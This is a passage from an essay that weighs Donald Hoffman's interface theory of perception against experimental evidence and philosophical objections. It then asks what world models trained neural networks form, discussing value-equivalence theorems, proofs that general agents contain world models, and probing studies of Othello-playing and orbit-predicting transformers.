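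Proffitt (2009), in *Affordances matter in geographical slant perception*, replied that the result doesn't apply to his own work with Bhalla. Durgin's participants looked at a ramp two metres long, while his had looked at large hills. Climbing a two-metre ramp takes little effort, so an effect that depends on effort might well be absent there.

This is a reasonable objection to one experiment, but the case for the effect has other weaknesses. Bhalla and Proffitt also reported that physical fitness affected how steep hills looked, but *Do Individual Differences and Aging Effects in the Estimation of Geographical Slant* points out that their comparison mixed up fitness with sex. *Task Construal Influences Estimations of the Environment* describes an experiment in which people with a full backpack said that walking took more effort and walked more slowly, but gave the same estimates of distance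 as they did with an empty one. Durgin's group also found that low blood sugar, which should make hills look steeper if effort matters, led to lower estimates of steepness when cues in the experiment suggested that lower ones were wanted.

The evidence therefore suggests that backpacks mostly change how steep people say a hill is, rather than how steep it looks to them. A much larger error occurs with or without a backpack. *Manipulation of expended effort and intent does not affect estimates of slant* reports that people typically overestimate slopes by 5 to 20 degrees, so a 10-degree hill might look like a 25-degree one. Despite this serious error, people could still perceive correctly which of two hills is steeper, and most choices of route depend only on that.

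### Combining sight and touch

*Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (Ernst and Banks, 2002) provides some of the strongest evidence that perception makes good use of information about physical quantities. Four observers judged the height of a simulated ridge that they could see, touch with finger and thumb, or both. The researchers could make the picture noisier and make the ridge look slightly taller or shorter than it felt.

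If two senses make independent errors, the best way to combine them is a weighted average in which the more consistent sense counts for more. The weight of each sense is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of its random errors. Suppose that sight has a σ of 3 millimetres and touch a σ of 4. Sight gets a weight of 0.64 and touch 0.36. If a ridge looks 55 millimetres high and feels 50, the best estimate is 53.2. This estimate has a σ of 2.4, smaller than that of either sense alone. If fog raised the σ of sight to 8, the weight of sight would fall to 0.2.

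Ernst and Banks first measured people's errors when using sight and touch separately, then put those measurements into a formula to predict how people would judge with both. The predictions were close to the results. As the picture became noisier, people relied less on sight and more on touch, by about the amount the formula predicted.

Not everyone combines the senses this well. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, 24 of 30 people judged weight more consistently with sight and touch together than with their better sense alone, but the other six did worse, and the group as a whole fell short of the best possible performance. *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision* explains why it is important to compare each person with their own better sense, and why the method used in some earlier studies can mislead. If half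 of a group is better at sight and half at touch, people who always use their better sense will beat the group's average for either sense without combining the two.

People can also learn to combine sight with a sense that no ancestor had. In *Bayes-Like Integration of a New Sensory Skill with Vision*, adults in virtual reality learned to judge distance from an artificial echo, then combined it with sight almost as well as the Bayesian formula allows. People without the training couldn't use the echo. Evolution cannot have tuned anyone's perception of that signal to its payoff, so people must inherit a perceptual system flexible enough to connect a new signal with a quantity, in this case distance, that they already perceive in another way.

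However, the formula covers only random errors. If sight and touch both exaggerated height by 10%, so would their weighted average, and Ernst and Banks's results would look the same. Their experiment shows that people use information about height efficiently, not that they perceive the ridge's height accurately.

### Size at a distance

A person walking away doesn't seem to shrink, although the image on the observer's retina does. Psychologists call this size constancy. Alfred Holway and Edwin Boring measured it in *Determinants of Apparent Visual Size with Distance Variant* (1941), with an observer sitting where two long corridors met. A disc of light stood in one corridor, 10 to 120 feet away. The observer adjusted the size of a second disc, 10 feet away in the other corridor, until the two looked equal.

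Holway and Boring sized the distant disc to cover one degree of the observer's view at every distance, so its image on the retina was always the same size. This required a disc about 2 inches across at 10 feet and about 25 inches across at 120 feet. An observer who judged by the image would have set the nearby disc to about 2 inches every time, while one who perceived the real size would have increased the setting twelvefold over that range.

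With both eyes open, the observers matched the real size closely, overshooting it slightly. With one eye, they were about as accurate. When they looked through a tiny hole, their settings fell well below the real size. When Holway and Boring also hid the corridor's walls and floor with a tunnel of black cloth, the settings nearly matched the size of the image on the retina. So people perceived size accurately as long as they had information about distance.

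The discs had no value to the observers, and the settings followed a physical quantity over a twelvefold range. But like the experiment on sight and touch, this one can't detect an error that affects everything equally. If both discs looked 20% too large, the observers would have chosen the same settings.

### Ants that count steps

The desert ant *Cataglyphis* has fewer than a million neurons in its brain, yet it can wander far in search of food and then run almost straight back to its nest. It finds its way by tracking the direction and distance of each part of its path. Martin Müller and Rüdiger Wehner showed in 1988 that the ant combines these parts using a simpler method than exact addition, which leads to small errors in a predictable direction.

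Matthias Wittlinger, Wehner and Harald Wolf found out how the ant measures distance in *The Ant Odometer* (2006). They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to food. At the food, they glued pig bristles to some ants' legs to lengthen them and cut other ants' legs shorter. They then put the ants in a second channel without a nest. An ant that expects to be home starts running back and forth, looking for the entrance.

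| Legs on the way home | Distance before searching |
|---|---|
| Normal | 10.2 m |
| On stilts | 15.3 m |
| Shortened | 5.8 m |

The ants had evidently taken about as many steps home as on the way out, but with longer or shorter legs those steps covered the wrong distance. When ants walked both ways with their altered legs, they searched at about the right place again.

An ant on stilts and a beetle that tries to mate with a bottle make the same kind of mistake. The ant relies on its number of steps and the beetle on a dimpled brown surface. These cues normally go together with what the animals need, and both animals fail when people break the connection. Yet the ant's failure is good evidence that it records distance, and that its record preserves proportion as well as order. Perception can therefore depend on a simple cue and still track a quantity accurately in normal conditions.

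The ant's tasks probably explain this accuracy. Food may be at any distance and in any direction, so an ant with a few fixed responses would usually miss the nest. A record of distance and direction works for every trip, as we would expect from Worden's argument about controlling a limb.

### Telling quantity from payoff

Most of these studies test accuracy by comparing a response with a measurement, such as the height of a ridge or the length of a channel. Hoffman counts measurements as part of the human interface, so the studies test accuracy about measurable quantities, not his wider claim.

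Studies of animals and people can help to decide whether perception tracks a quantity or its payoff. They are most useful when payoff peaks at an intermediate amount, because perception then can't track both. An experimenter can choose one amount below the peak and one above it with equal payoffs, and test whether they seem the same to the perceiver.

Taste comes close to such a test. In *The Sweetness and Pleasantness of Sugars* (1971), Howard Moskowitz reported that stronger sugar solutions tasted sweeter, but that pleasantness rose and then fell as concentration increased. A weak solution and a very strong one can therefore be equally pleasant even though one tastes much sweeter. People seem to perceive both the amount of sugar and something like its value. However, pleasantness is only a rough guide to reproductive payoff, and very strong sugar solutions may have been too rare in the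 past for selection to act on how they taste.

No experiments from 2025 or 2026 seem to test the interface theory directly in this way. The recent work on approaching sounds comes closest, but it tests whether one bias protects people, and the interface theory doesn't depend on that bias.

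## What would follow about reality and knowledge

Perception is selective if it leaves things out, and biased if its errors tend in one direction. Hoffman's claim about space and time is that perception has the wrong vocabulary, meaning that its basic terms, such as slope, distance and object, don't apply to the world at all. This goes well beyond what experiments on hearing or taste could establish.

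Nobody disputes that perception is selective, and there is good evidence that it is sometimes biased. But evidence of bias does not support the claim that perception describes the world in the wrong terms, such as slope. To say that a 10-degree hill looks like a 25-degree one assumes that the hill has a slope. If nothing in reality has a slope, neither figure is closer to the truth. Hoffman and colleagues accept this consequence, and so define an illusion as a perception that fails to guide adaptive behaviour.

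### From payoffs to space-time

Hoffman's inference from payoffs to the wrong vocabulary has six steps.

1. Natural selection acts on perception only through reproductive payoff. This is a premise from biology, which his critics mostly share.
2. Very few payoff functions preserve any given structure in the world. The theorems support this for order, and with some qualifications for other structures, if every payoff function counts equally.
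3. Selection has therefore almost certainly not tuned our percepts to preserve the world's structure. This follows only if percepts match payoffs closely and one encoding doesn't have to serve many different tasks. No theorem establishes either condition.
4. We perceive the world as objects in space and time. This is an observation.
5. An observer could perceive space-time in a world that has none. The Invention of Space-Time Theorem supports this.
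6. Space, time and objects therefore almost certainly belong to our interface and not to reality. No theorem supports this.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. The railway diagram above a carriage door doesn't preserve distances, but the stations are still some distance apart. In the same way, percepts might not preserve the structure of space even though space exists. Proving that an observer *could* invent space-time also doesn't establish how likely it is that we did.

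In their reply for the Psychonomic Society, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash point out that a world without space-time could look exactly as ours does. If so, how things look is evidence neither for nor against their view.

### The Invention of Space-Time Theorem

The theorem is a special case of a more general theorem about symmetry, which concerns a group of actions. A group is a set of actions, such as quarter turns, in which doing any two in succession has the same effect as doing one action in the set, and every action can be undone.

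The main condition is that each of these actions must change the observer's percept in a fixed way, whatever else is going on in the world. In symbols, P(*g*·*w*) = *g*·P(*w*), where *w* is the world state, *g* is the action and P is the encoding. For any two percepts, some action must also lead from one to the other.

Suppose a robot has four percepts, north, east, south and west, and a quarter turn to the right always changes each into the next. Each world state also includes a number that the robot can't perceive, and a turn may change this number in any way. After four turns the robot sees north again, but the number may have gone from 3 to 17. The robot perceives a perfect rotational symmetry that the world as a whole doesn't have.

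The Invention of Space-Time Theorem replaces quarter turns with the symmetries of special relativity, which include rotations, shifts in position and time, and changes between viewpoints moving steadily relative to each other. Hoffman and his co-authors conclude that an observer could perceive space-time even if the world had none, or had it only locally. They suggest that selection might produce such an observer because perceived distance might represent the fitness an animal would lose by moving. An apple would look far away because reaching it would take a lot of energy.

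No real observer can perform every action in the group the theorem requires. For example, the group includes shifts backwards in time.

The theorem's main condition also guarantees that the world has some structure. In the robot example, the hidden numbers change without any pattern, but all the states that look north become states that look east, all the states that look east become states that look south, and so on. The symmetry must therefore hold among the groups of states that the observer tells apart, even if it doesn't hold in the world's full detail.

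Hoffman and his co-authors also predict that physicists will find something more fundamental than space-time, and that no object has a definite position or spin while nobody observes it. They cite as evidence experiments on entangled particles, including one with two electrons 1.3 kilometres apart. They accept that their view implies that neurons, being objects, cause none of our behaviour.

Those experiments are evidence against theories in which particles have definite properties and nothing can influence them faster than light. They don't rule out definite properties altogether, because Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which particles always have positions and can affect one another instantly at a distance, predicts the same results. If space-time arises from something deeper, as many physicists suspect, it may still be real in the way that temperature is, even though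 a single molecule has none.

### Whether accuracy requires resemblance

Cohen thinks Hoffman's group misunderstands accuracy. A representation can be accurate without resembling what it represents. The sentence "snow is white" is accurate, for example, although the words are neither snowy nor white. In Cohen's view, a percept's content is how it represents the world as being, and the percept is accurate if the world is that way. So one must know a percept's content before judging its accuracy.

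Some dragonflies look for water by detecting horizontally polarised light, so they sometimes lay their eggs on shiny tombstones. At a tombstone, the dragonfly's percept is false if it means "water here" but true if it means "horizontally polarised light here". Cohen says Hoffman's group needs a reason to choose the reading that makes it false.

Cohen makes the same point about the foraging games. The colours the loser sees accurately indicate the quantity of food, and the colours the winner sees accurately indicate the payoff, so the games compare two accurate perceivers. He also rejects the objection that selection has shaped perception to represent *only* payoffs. Real animals, he replies, detect payoffs by detecting things like colour and shape, so selection for one ability is also selection for the other.

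Hoffman and colleagues answer that they required percepts only to preserve the relations among things in the world, not to be identical to those things. They add that information theory can measure how much information a signal carries without specifying its content. They also deny that payoffs are features of the world in the relevant sense, because an organism's payoffs cease to exist when the organism does.

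Cohen responded in the comments on Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* that his having a hand also depends on an organism, yet he can see that he has one. He also argues that measuring information requires deciding which states count as different. In the experiment with the robot Robby, for instance, quantities of 4 and 6 count as different if the signal is about quantity, but as the same if it is about payoff, since both are worth 9 points.

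Cohen is right that information and accuracy are different. A clock that stays exactly ten minutes fast carries as much information about the time as a correct clock, but it always shows the wrong time.

His objection still leaves open the claim that ordinary perception has the wrong vocabulary. If a percept's content is that a round object is a metre away, the percept is accurate only if round objects and distances exist. Hoffman's group proposes instead that percepts concern what to do to survive, much as a desktop icon indicates that clicking on it will open a file. By Cohen's definition, a percept of that kind is accurate whenever the action has the indicated result. The interface theory would then be a theory about the content of percepts, and most of that content would be true.

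### Whether anyone holds the rejected view

In his commentary for the Psychonomic Society, Hummel says he knows of no perception scientist who takes seriously the idea that percepts match the world's structure exactly. Even most Bayesians, he says, claim only that a percept is likely to be correct in a much weaker sense. He thinks perception preserves most of the relations that matter for the perceiver's goals. He calls such a partial map a "q-morph", a term from a 1986 book by John Holland and colleagues.

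Hoffman's group replies that at least one perception scientist, Pizlo, does hold a strong view. He wrote in his commentary that the symmetrical shapes of objects allow people to perceive the objects' shapes, sizes, positions and distances veridically. The group also counts q-morphs as hybrid realist encodings, which it says lose to interfaces tuned to fitness.

The group's classification has no separate category for the partly accurate perception that Hummel defends. A perceiver that keeps order but loses proportion, as in the ordered encoding of water, counts as a strict interface if the modelled world includes proportion. A perceiver whose percepts follow no order at all belongs to the same class. When strict interfaces win, the winning perceivers could therefore be partly accurate in the way Hummel proposes.

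Hummel's objection doesn't answer the claim about vocabulary, because a q-morph also describes relations among things like objects and distances. He also argues that if that claim is true, we can never know that it is, because we couldn't know reality. The Psychonomic Society reply is that no scientific theory can be proved, and that a theory can still make predictions that turn out false. This is a fair defence of theories in general, but Hoffman's theory raises a special problem about its own evidence.

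### Whether the argument defeats itself

Biologists learned about evolution by examining things such as fossils, finches and chromosomes. If Hoffman is right, none of these is what it appears to be, and there were no millions of years in which species could evolve. His conclusion would undermine the evidence for evolution, which is his first premise.

*Debunking interface theory* (Bagwell, 2023) argues that Hoffman's case defeats itself in this way, and *Hoffman's Conscious Realism* (Allan, 2022) lists self-refutation among the theory's most serious problems. Korman says in *Debunking Arguments in Metaethics and Metaphysics* that any explanation of why minds represent some regions of space as empty and others as full is bound to mention that an animal must track such things accurately to get around. The usual evolutionary explanation of spatial perception therefore assumes that space exists,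 which adds to the difficulty for Hoffman.

Hoffman could treat his argument as a *reductio*, assuming both ordinary biology and accurate perception in order to show that they contradict each other. If the steps were sound, this would be a serious problem for biologists who accept both. But it wouldn't support the interface theory, which also claims that selection tuned our percepts to fitness. That claim requires evolution to be true in some form.

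Hoffman answers that he needs only an abstract form of evolutionary theory, universal Darwinism, which holds that selection occurs wherever things copy themselves with variation and unequal success, whether they are genes, tunes or computer programs. Evolutionary game theory expresses this idea mathematically through strategies and payoffs, without DNA or bodies. In *There will never be a theory of everything*, Hoffman adds that scientific theories are provisional models that lead to their own replacement. *Perception, Evolution, and the Explanatory Scope of Scientific Theories* (2024), a reply to Bagwell, mainly argues that a theory's mathematics can overturn the concepts the theory started with.

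Bagwell argues that the appeal to universal Darwinism leads to a fatal dilemma, and Hoffman does seem to face an awkward choice. If the abstract theory is only mathematics, it describes what happens to anything that copies itself but gives no reason to think that human perception arose this way, because those reasons come from biology. If the theory instead describes reality, then reality contains copying, competition and change. Something like time would also have to exist outside our interface, because the replicator equation gives the rate at which a strategy's share changes.

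Theories can reveal their own limits. General relativity, for example, predicts conditions inside black holes in which its equations break down. But when physicists replace a theory, they usually keep its concepts as approximations, and engineers still use Newton's account of gravity to guide spacecraft. If the concepts of organism and year also survive as approximations, they capture something about reality, and Hoffman's conclusion is much weaker than it sounds.

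Hoffman also has to trust the logic and mathematics in his proofs, which evolved brains produced. He and his co-authors answer that each mental faculty faces its own selection pressures. Someone who can work out that two equally valuable meals are worth twice as much as one might do better than a neighbour who can't, so selection may favour some accuracy in arithmetic.

Pendaran Roberts objects on Leiter Reports that the argument against the accuracy of perception would apply equally to reasoning. He adds that we could not use our logic to test whether it was an exception, just as we cannot check a clock against itself.

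Counting supports Roberts's comparison. The digits 0 to 9 form 100 ordered pairs with 19 possible sums, so there are about 10¹²⁸ ways to assign one of those sums to each pair, and only one of them is addition. If we counted every assignment equally, as Hoffman's group counts payoff functions, we'd have to conclude that evolved creatures almost certainly can't add.

That conclusion is absurd because addition is useful in so many tasks that a creature with a wrong rule for it would keep making harmful mistakes. But a fixed perceptual system also serves many tasks. Hoffman can still say that arithmetic applies to every kind of quantity, whereas an animal may need only a few facts about any particular kind. That would justify expecting perception to be less accurate than arithmetic, but not expecting it to be completely inaccurate.

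### Whether relations are enough

Structural realism is the view that we can know how things in the world are related even if we can't know what they are in themselves. In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall defended it with an example from optics. Augustin Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in an elastic ether, and in the 1820s he used this idea to derive equations for how much light a surface reflects. There is no such ether, but the same equations follow from James Clerk Maxwell's later theory of electromagnetism, so Fresnel was right about how the quantities are related even though he was wrong about what light is.

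Bertrand Russell observed in 1912 that a marching regiment has a different shape from each point of view, but the men always appear in the same order. He concluded that the order belongs to physical space. Hoffman's group replies with the symmetry theorem, which shows that a feature can stay the same from every viewpoint even if the world doesn't have that feature in full detail.

Edelman argues that percepts can be truthful about relations. Hoffman and colleagues' second reply is that such perceivers are critical realists, which lost in the evolutionary games. But that result depends on the conditions. In Berke and colleagues' simulations with many tasks, perceivers that preserve order win.

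The mathematician Max Newman raised a more serious problem for structural realism in 1928, when he criticised Russell's later work. If we say only that the world contains *some* relation with a certain structure, we say almost nothing, because any large enough collection of things can be arranged to fit. For example, a chair, the moon, a toothache and the number 7 can be put in order, just as four men can be put in a line. Structural realists therefore have to say which relations we know.

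Hoffman's own theorem suggests that the robot knows how its actions change the world from one group of states to another. It doesn't know what a turn is or how the hidden number changes, but it correctly expects to see north again after four turns. If it expected this after five, it would be wrong, so it has learned something about the world.

Hoffman can reply that a single percept may group states that have nothing in common except their payoff. The robot would then know the world only as its senses divide it up. That limits its knowledge but still allows a good deal of it. If something in the world has the order and proportions that we attribute to distance, and responds to our movements as distance should, we have good reason to say that "distance" is our word for it, even if it is nothing like our experience of space.

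### Plantinga's argument about beliefs

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga has argued since the early 1990s that people who accept both evolution and naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God, have a reason to distrust all their beliefs. He presents this as an objection to naturalism, not to evolution.

1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that our minds form mostly true beliefs is low, or at least we can't tell what it is.
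2. Anyone who accepts both views and sees this has a reason to doubt every belief they hold.
3. Those beliefs include naturalism and evolution.

Plantinga concludes that nobody can rationally accept both naturalism and evolution after seeing what they imply together. He intends to show that this combination defeats itself, whereas Hoffman has to answer the objection that his own argument does.

Plantinga supports the first premise by arguing that selection acts on behaviour, and that false beliefs can produce the right behaviour. He imagines a prehistoric man, Paul, who wants to pet a tiger but survives because he believes the best way to pet it is to run away from it. Plantinga also calculates that if someone has 1,000 independent beliefs, each as likely to be false as true, the chance that at least three quarters of them are true is less than one in 10⁵⁸.

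Beliefs differ from percepts because people can reason with them. Measuring the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion corrects the belief that their lengths differ, but the lines still look unequal. The sun and the moon look about equally far away, but astronomers inferred that the sun is nearly 400 times farther. Inference can correct beliefs based on perception, though it can also turn one false belief into many. Hoffman relies on inference to reason about reality beyond the interface, so he needs Plantinga's first premise to be false at least for logic and mathematics.

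One strong reply to Plantinga is that beliefs are not independent, and each has to work with many desires. Paul's mistake saves him only because he also has an odd wish. Suppose he wants to keep his son away from the tiger. If he thinks running away will bring someone closer to it, he will tell the boy not to run. He would need a different lucky error for each desire to behave sensibly in every situation, whereas one true belief about where the tiger is would work with all of them. This is the many-task argument for accurate perception, applied to beliefs. It works best for practical matters and gives less support to beliefs about God or the ultimate nature of reality, which rarely affect survival as directly.

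Plantinga answers with a case in which the errors are systematic. He imagines a tribe whose members think that everything is a witch. They believe that one witch is good to eat and that another will eat them if it gets the chance. There are no witches, so all these beliefs are false, but they still guide action well.

The tribe in Plantinga's example has the wrong vocabulary, much as Hoffman says we all do. But its members know which things are food and which are predators, and they could use that knowledge to reach many other true conclusions. The example shows that selection can leave a basic mistake uncorrected, but not that creatures who make such a mistake know nothing about the world.

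## What training makes a network represent

The dispute about animal perception also applies to trained neural networks. Like an animal's senses, a network turns inputs into internal states, and training keeps or changes those states according to how well the network performs.

### How training resembles selection

Training usually works by gradient descent. A program runs the network on some examples and calculates its loss, a number that rises as the outputs get worse. For each of the network's adjustable settings, called weights, the program works out whether a slight increase or decrease would lower the loss. It then moves every weight a little in that direction and repeats the process many times. The loss usually depends only on the outputs, so the network's internal states affect it only through the outputs they produce. Similarly, percepts affect an animal's fitness only through what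 the animal does.

Dalla Riva maps his model onto multi-task learning, in which one network learns several jobs at once. His single encoding corresponds to the part of the network that all the jobs share, and each of his tasks to the loss for one job. He credits learning theorists with the earlier insight that sharing a representation across related tasks can help it generalise.

In evolution, mutations are random and selection acts on an organism's total success, whereas gradient descent calculates a separate correction for every weight. In Dalla Riva's simulations, mutation kept destroying distinctions that mattered only slightly, and selection was too weak to remove the mutants. Gradient descent doesn't cause this kind of random damage, so a trained network might keep minor distinctions that an evolved animal would lose. The cooperating agents with false beliefs about their payoffs also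 needed a population of competing relatives, which ordinary training doesn't have.

An animal spends energy on every neuron, but a designer normally fixes a network's size in advance, so using more of that capacity doesn't raise the loss. Much network training therefore resembles the version of the foraging game with a peaked payoff in which gathering information carried no penalty and exact perceivers won.

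Many networks, including language models, first learn by predicting data, which is not much like reproducing. A forager can get the same payoff from too little water and too much, but a network that has to predict the quantity of water lowers its loss only by getting the quantity right. Training therefore directly rewards accuracy about the data. However, the data are only a record of the world, and a network might predict the record without representing whatever produced it. People also made the record with their own senses, instruments and words, so we can't use a network trained on it to determine whether space and objects are the right terms for describing reality.

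### Right values from a wrong model

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, is closer to foraging. Some of these programs learn a model that predicts the results of each action, and use it to plan. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) ask what such a model has to get right in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

The value of a state is the total reward the program can expect from it, with later rewards counting for less. A program can calculate values by repeating the Bellman update, which replaces the value of state *s* with the average of

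*r* + *γv*(*s*′),

where *r* is the immediate reward, *v*(*s*′) is the value of the next state and *γ* is a discount below 1. The average depends on the program's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if both models give the same updates for all of them.

In a hypothetical example, an action leads to state A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2. The states are worth 10, 0 and 5, so the action's average value is 6. A model with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 also gives 6. A program that plans with this model will therefore value the action correctly, even though every probability is wrong and the model implies that C never happens.

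Suppose the program gets a second goal, for which B is worth 10 and the other states are worth nothing. The true average is 3, but the false model gives 4. Only the true probabilities give the right average for both goals, because the two averages and the fact that the probabilities add up to 1 determine all three probabilities.

Grimm and colleagues prove a general version. With *S* states, *A* actions, *m* sufficiently different policies and *k* sufficiently different value functions, the number of independent ways in which a value-equivalent model can still go wrong about what follows each action is at most

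*S*(*SA* − *mk*).

For 10 states, 4 actions and 4 suitable policies, this allows up to 200 with five value functions and none with ten. Adding a value function that is a weighted sum of the others doesn't reduce the number. As in Dalla Riva's theorem, goals force accuracy only if they differ in the right ways.

The false models also have an advantage when capacity is limited. Grimm and colleagues limited the complexity of models in two small simulated worlds, one with four connected rooms and one where the program catches falling objects. Models trained to give the right values led to better behaviour than models trained to predict the next state, especially under the tightest limits. The payoff-tuned perceivers with few colours had the same advantage.

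Trying more ways of pursuing the same reward doesn't necessarily force a program's model to be accurate. If a clock on the wall never affects the reward, no policy's value depends on it, and the model would need to represent the clock only if the program had a goal that involved it. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise describes value-equivalent models as able to ignore anything irrelevant to the task.

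### Agents that must contain a model

Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind go in the other direction, from good performance to an accurate model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision that doesn't affect the facts it depends on, such as a bet on the weather. An investigator changes the environment and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must then do well without further training.

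For example, an agent may have learned that storms follow low barometer readings. If someone holds the needle at "low", the agent should ignore the reading, but if the air pressure falls, it should bet on a storm. An agent that responds correctly in both cases must have information about what causes what, not only about what usually goes together.

The agent's choices can also reveal probabilities. Suppose it bets on whether a hidden lamp is on, and the lamp is on 20% of the time. An experimenter announces that she will switch the lamp on with probability *q* and otherwise leave it alone. The probability that it is on is then *q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), which reaches one half when *q* is 0.375. As *q* increases, an agent that bets as well as possible will change its bet from "off" to "on" at that point, and an observer can calculate the 20% from the value of *q* at which the bet changes.

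Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all decision problems of this kind, one can reconstruct the causal relations and probabilities of everything that affects the agent's payoff. The proof requires the agent to choose optimally after every change to any single variable, including variables it can't observe, and after random mixtures of such changes. If the agent falls slightly short of the best payoff, the errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links.

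The theorem involves only one payoff function, but a changeable environment has the effect that many goals had in the earlier models, much as it did for the sparrows whose worms shrank. The guarantee does not cover facts that never affect the payoff.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. They assume a finite number of states, fixed probabilities of moving between them, at least two actions, and a way to reach any state from any other. The agent observes the state exactly and doesn't choose at random. A goal can be a sequence of steps or a choice between such sequences. The depth of a sequence is the number of steps in it. An agent with a failure rate of 10% succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to a given depth.

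An agent's choice between goals can reveal a probability. Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp 30% of the time. The agent's first move commits it to one of two goals, either that the lamp lights at most *r* times or that it lights more than *r* times. It must then press the button ten times. The lamp lights at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65, so the best agent chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is 2 and "at most *r*" when *r* is 3. This switch shows that the button's probability of lighting the lamp is between about 0.26 and 0.36. A hundred presses would narrow the range.

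Richens and colleagues prove that the error in a recovered probability *P* is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))),

where *n* is the depth and *δ* is the failure rate. They also prove that an agent that is perfect only at immediate goals need not contain a model. If it always presses the better of two buttons, an observer learns which is better, but the two might work 20% and 10% of the time, or 90% and 80%.

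The number of goals is only a rough guide to what an agent must represent. Perfect performance on every immediate goal does not usefully constrain the probabilities, but the proof for deeper goals uses only *n* well-chosen goals to recover a probability. Depth matters because the right choice in a long task depends on how likely each step is to work, not just on which action is best.

The guarantee requires the agent to be competent at every goal in the relevant set, which is demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that, for any failure rate below 100%, an agent that is less than optimal and chooses using only its current state and goal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Small weaknesses compound, so an agent that succeeds at one step 95% as often as the best agent will complete 100 such steps in a row less than 1% as often.

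Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, meaning one possible result of one action in one state. Their bound requires good performance only on goals that isolate that transition. The table compares the largest possible errors for a true probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%.

| Depth of goals | Competent at all goals (Richens and colleagues) | Competent at goals about one transition (Lu and colleagues) |
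|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

An agent can thus have an accurate model of the steps it relies on and a false model of everything else. The test procedure in the main text takes the true probability as an input, so an investigator can use it only where that probability is already known.

Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main condition, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

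These theorems support Hoffman's critics less than the title *General agents contain world models* suggests. That paper's 2025 theorem assumes that the agent observes the true state, so it concerns knowledge of what actions do and leaves open whether the senses are accurate. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state. But if every goal is about what the agent will observe, a model that predicts observations is enough, regardless of what produces them. "Contain" also means only that one can calculate the model from the agent's choices, and the agent may not use any such model to make them.

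### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Researchers can also look inside a network directly, as Kenneth Li and colleagues did in a 2023 study using Othello, a board game in which players place discs on 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict legal moves from the moves so far. The network had about 25 million weights. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) emphasises that the researchers never gave it the rules or showed it a board.

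Whether a move is legal depends on discs all over the board, so the network could benefit from tracking them. Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate program, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, and it succeeded. But a probe may find information that the network never uses, so they altered the activity to represent a different board, and the network's predictions changed to match. According to Richens and Everitt, this worked even for boards unlike any in the training data.

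Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a much simpler probe works if it labels discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent rather than as black or white. That labelling suits the network's task, since the legal moves depend on whose turn it is. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the network also represents which discs have just flipped, and that later researchers could read the board state even from a single-layer transformer.

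Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board when they learn something new. They randomly labelled every board 0 or 1, trained each network a little further on a few labelled games, and checked its answers for other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that have reached the same board, and often different answers for different boards. The table gives scores for three of their five types of network, where 1 is perfect. The "new" networks learned the labels without any earlier training on Othello.

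| Network | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, new | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Simple recurrent network, new | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Simple recurrent network, trained on Othello | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Mamba, new | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Mamba, trained on Othello | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Training on Othello made the recurrent network and Mamba, which both carry a running summary of the game, treat identical boards more alike. It did not have this effect on the transformer. All three became more likely to give different boards the same answer.

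Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. This looks like perception tuned to one task, predicting the next move. A player would need those squares later in the game, but a transformer may have less need to keep track of them because it can use the full list of moves so far each time it makes a prediction.

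The scores in the last column need some caution, because the test penalises similar answers for similar boards. A learner that knows the board well might still give such answers, as a person probably would. This doesn't explain different answers for identical boards. The results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, since a network can hold information about the board and use it to predict moves without relying on it for a new task.

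### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses in the early 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a force that falls with the square of the distance. A network could predict orbits by representing either their shape or the force that produces them.

They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, first in our solar system, with 1% of the true forces as examples, and then across 10,000 solar systems. Finally, they used a program to search for formulas that describe the predicted forces.

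The formulas were nonsense. In one sample of solar systems, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19*m*)), where *m* is the mass of one of the bodies. Each of five samples produced a different formula, and three of the formulas didn't involve distance. A comparison program given the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law every time.

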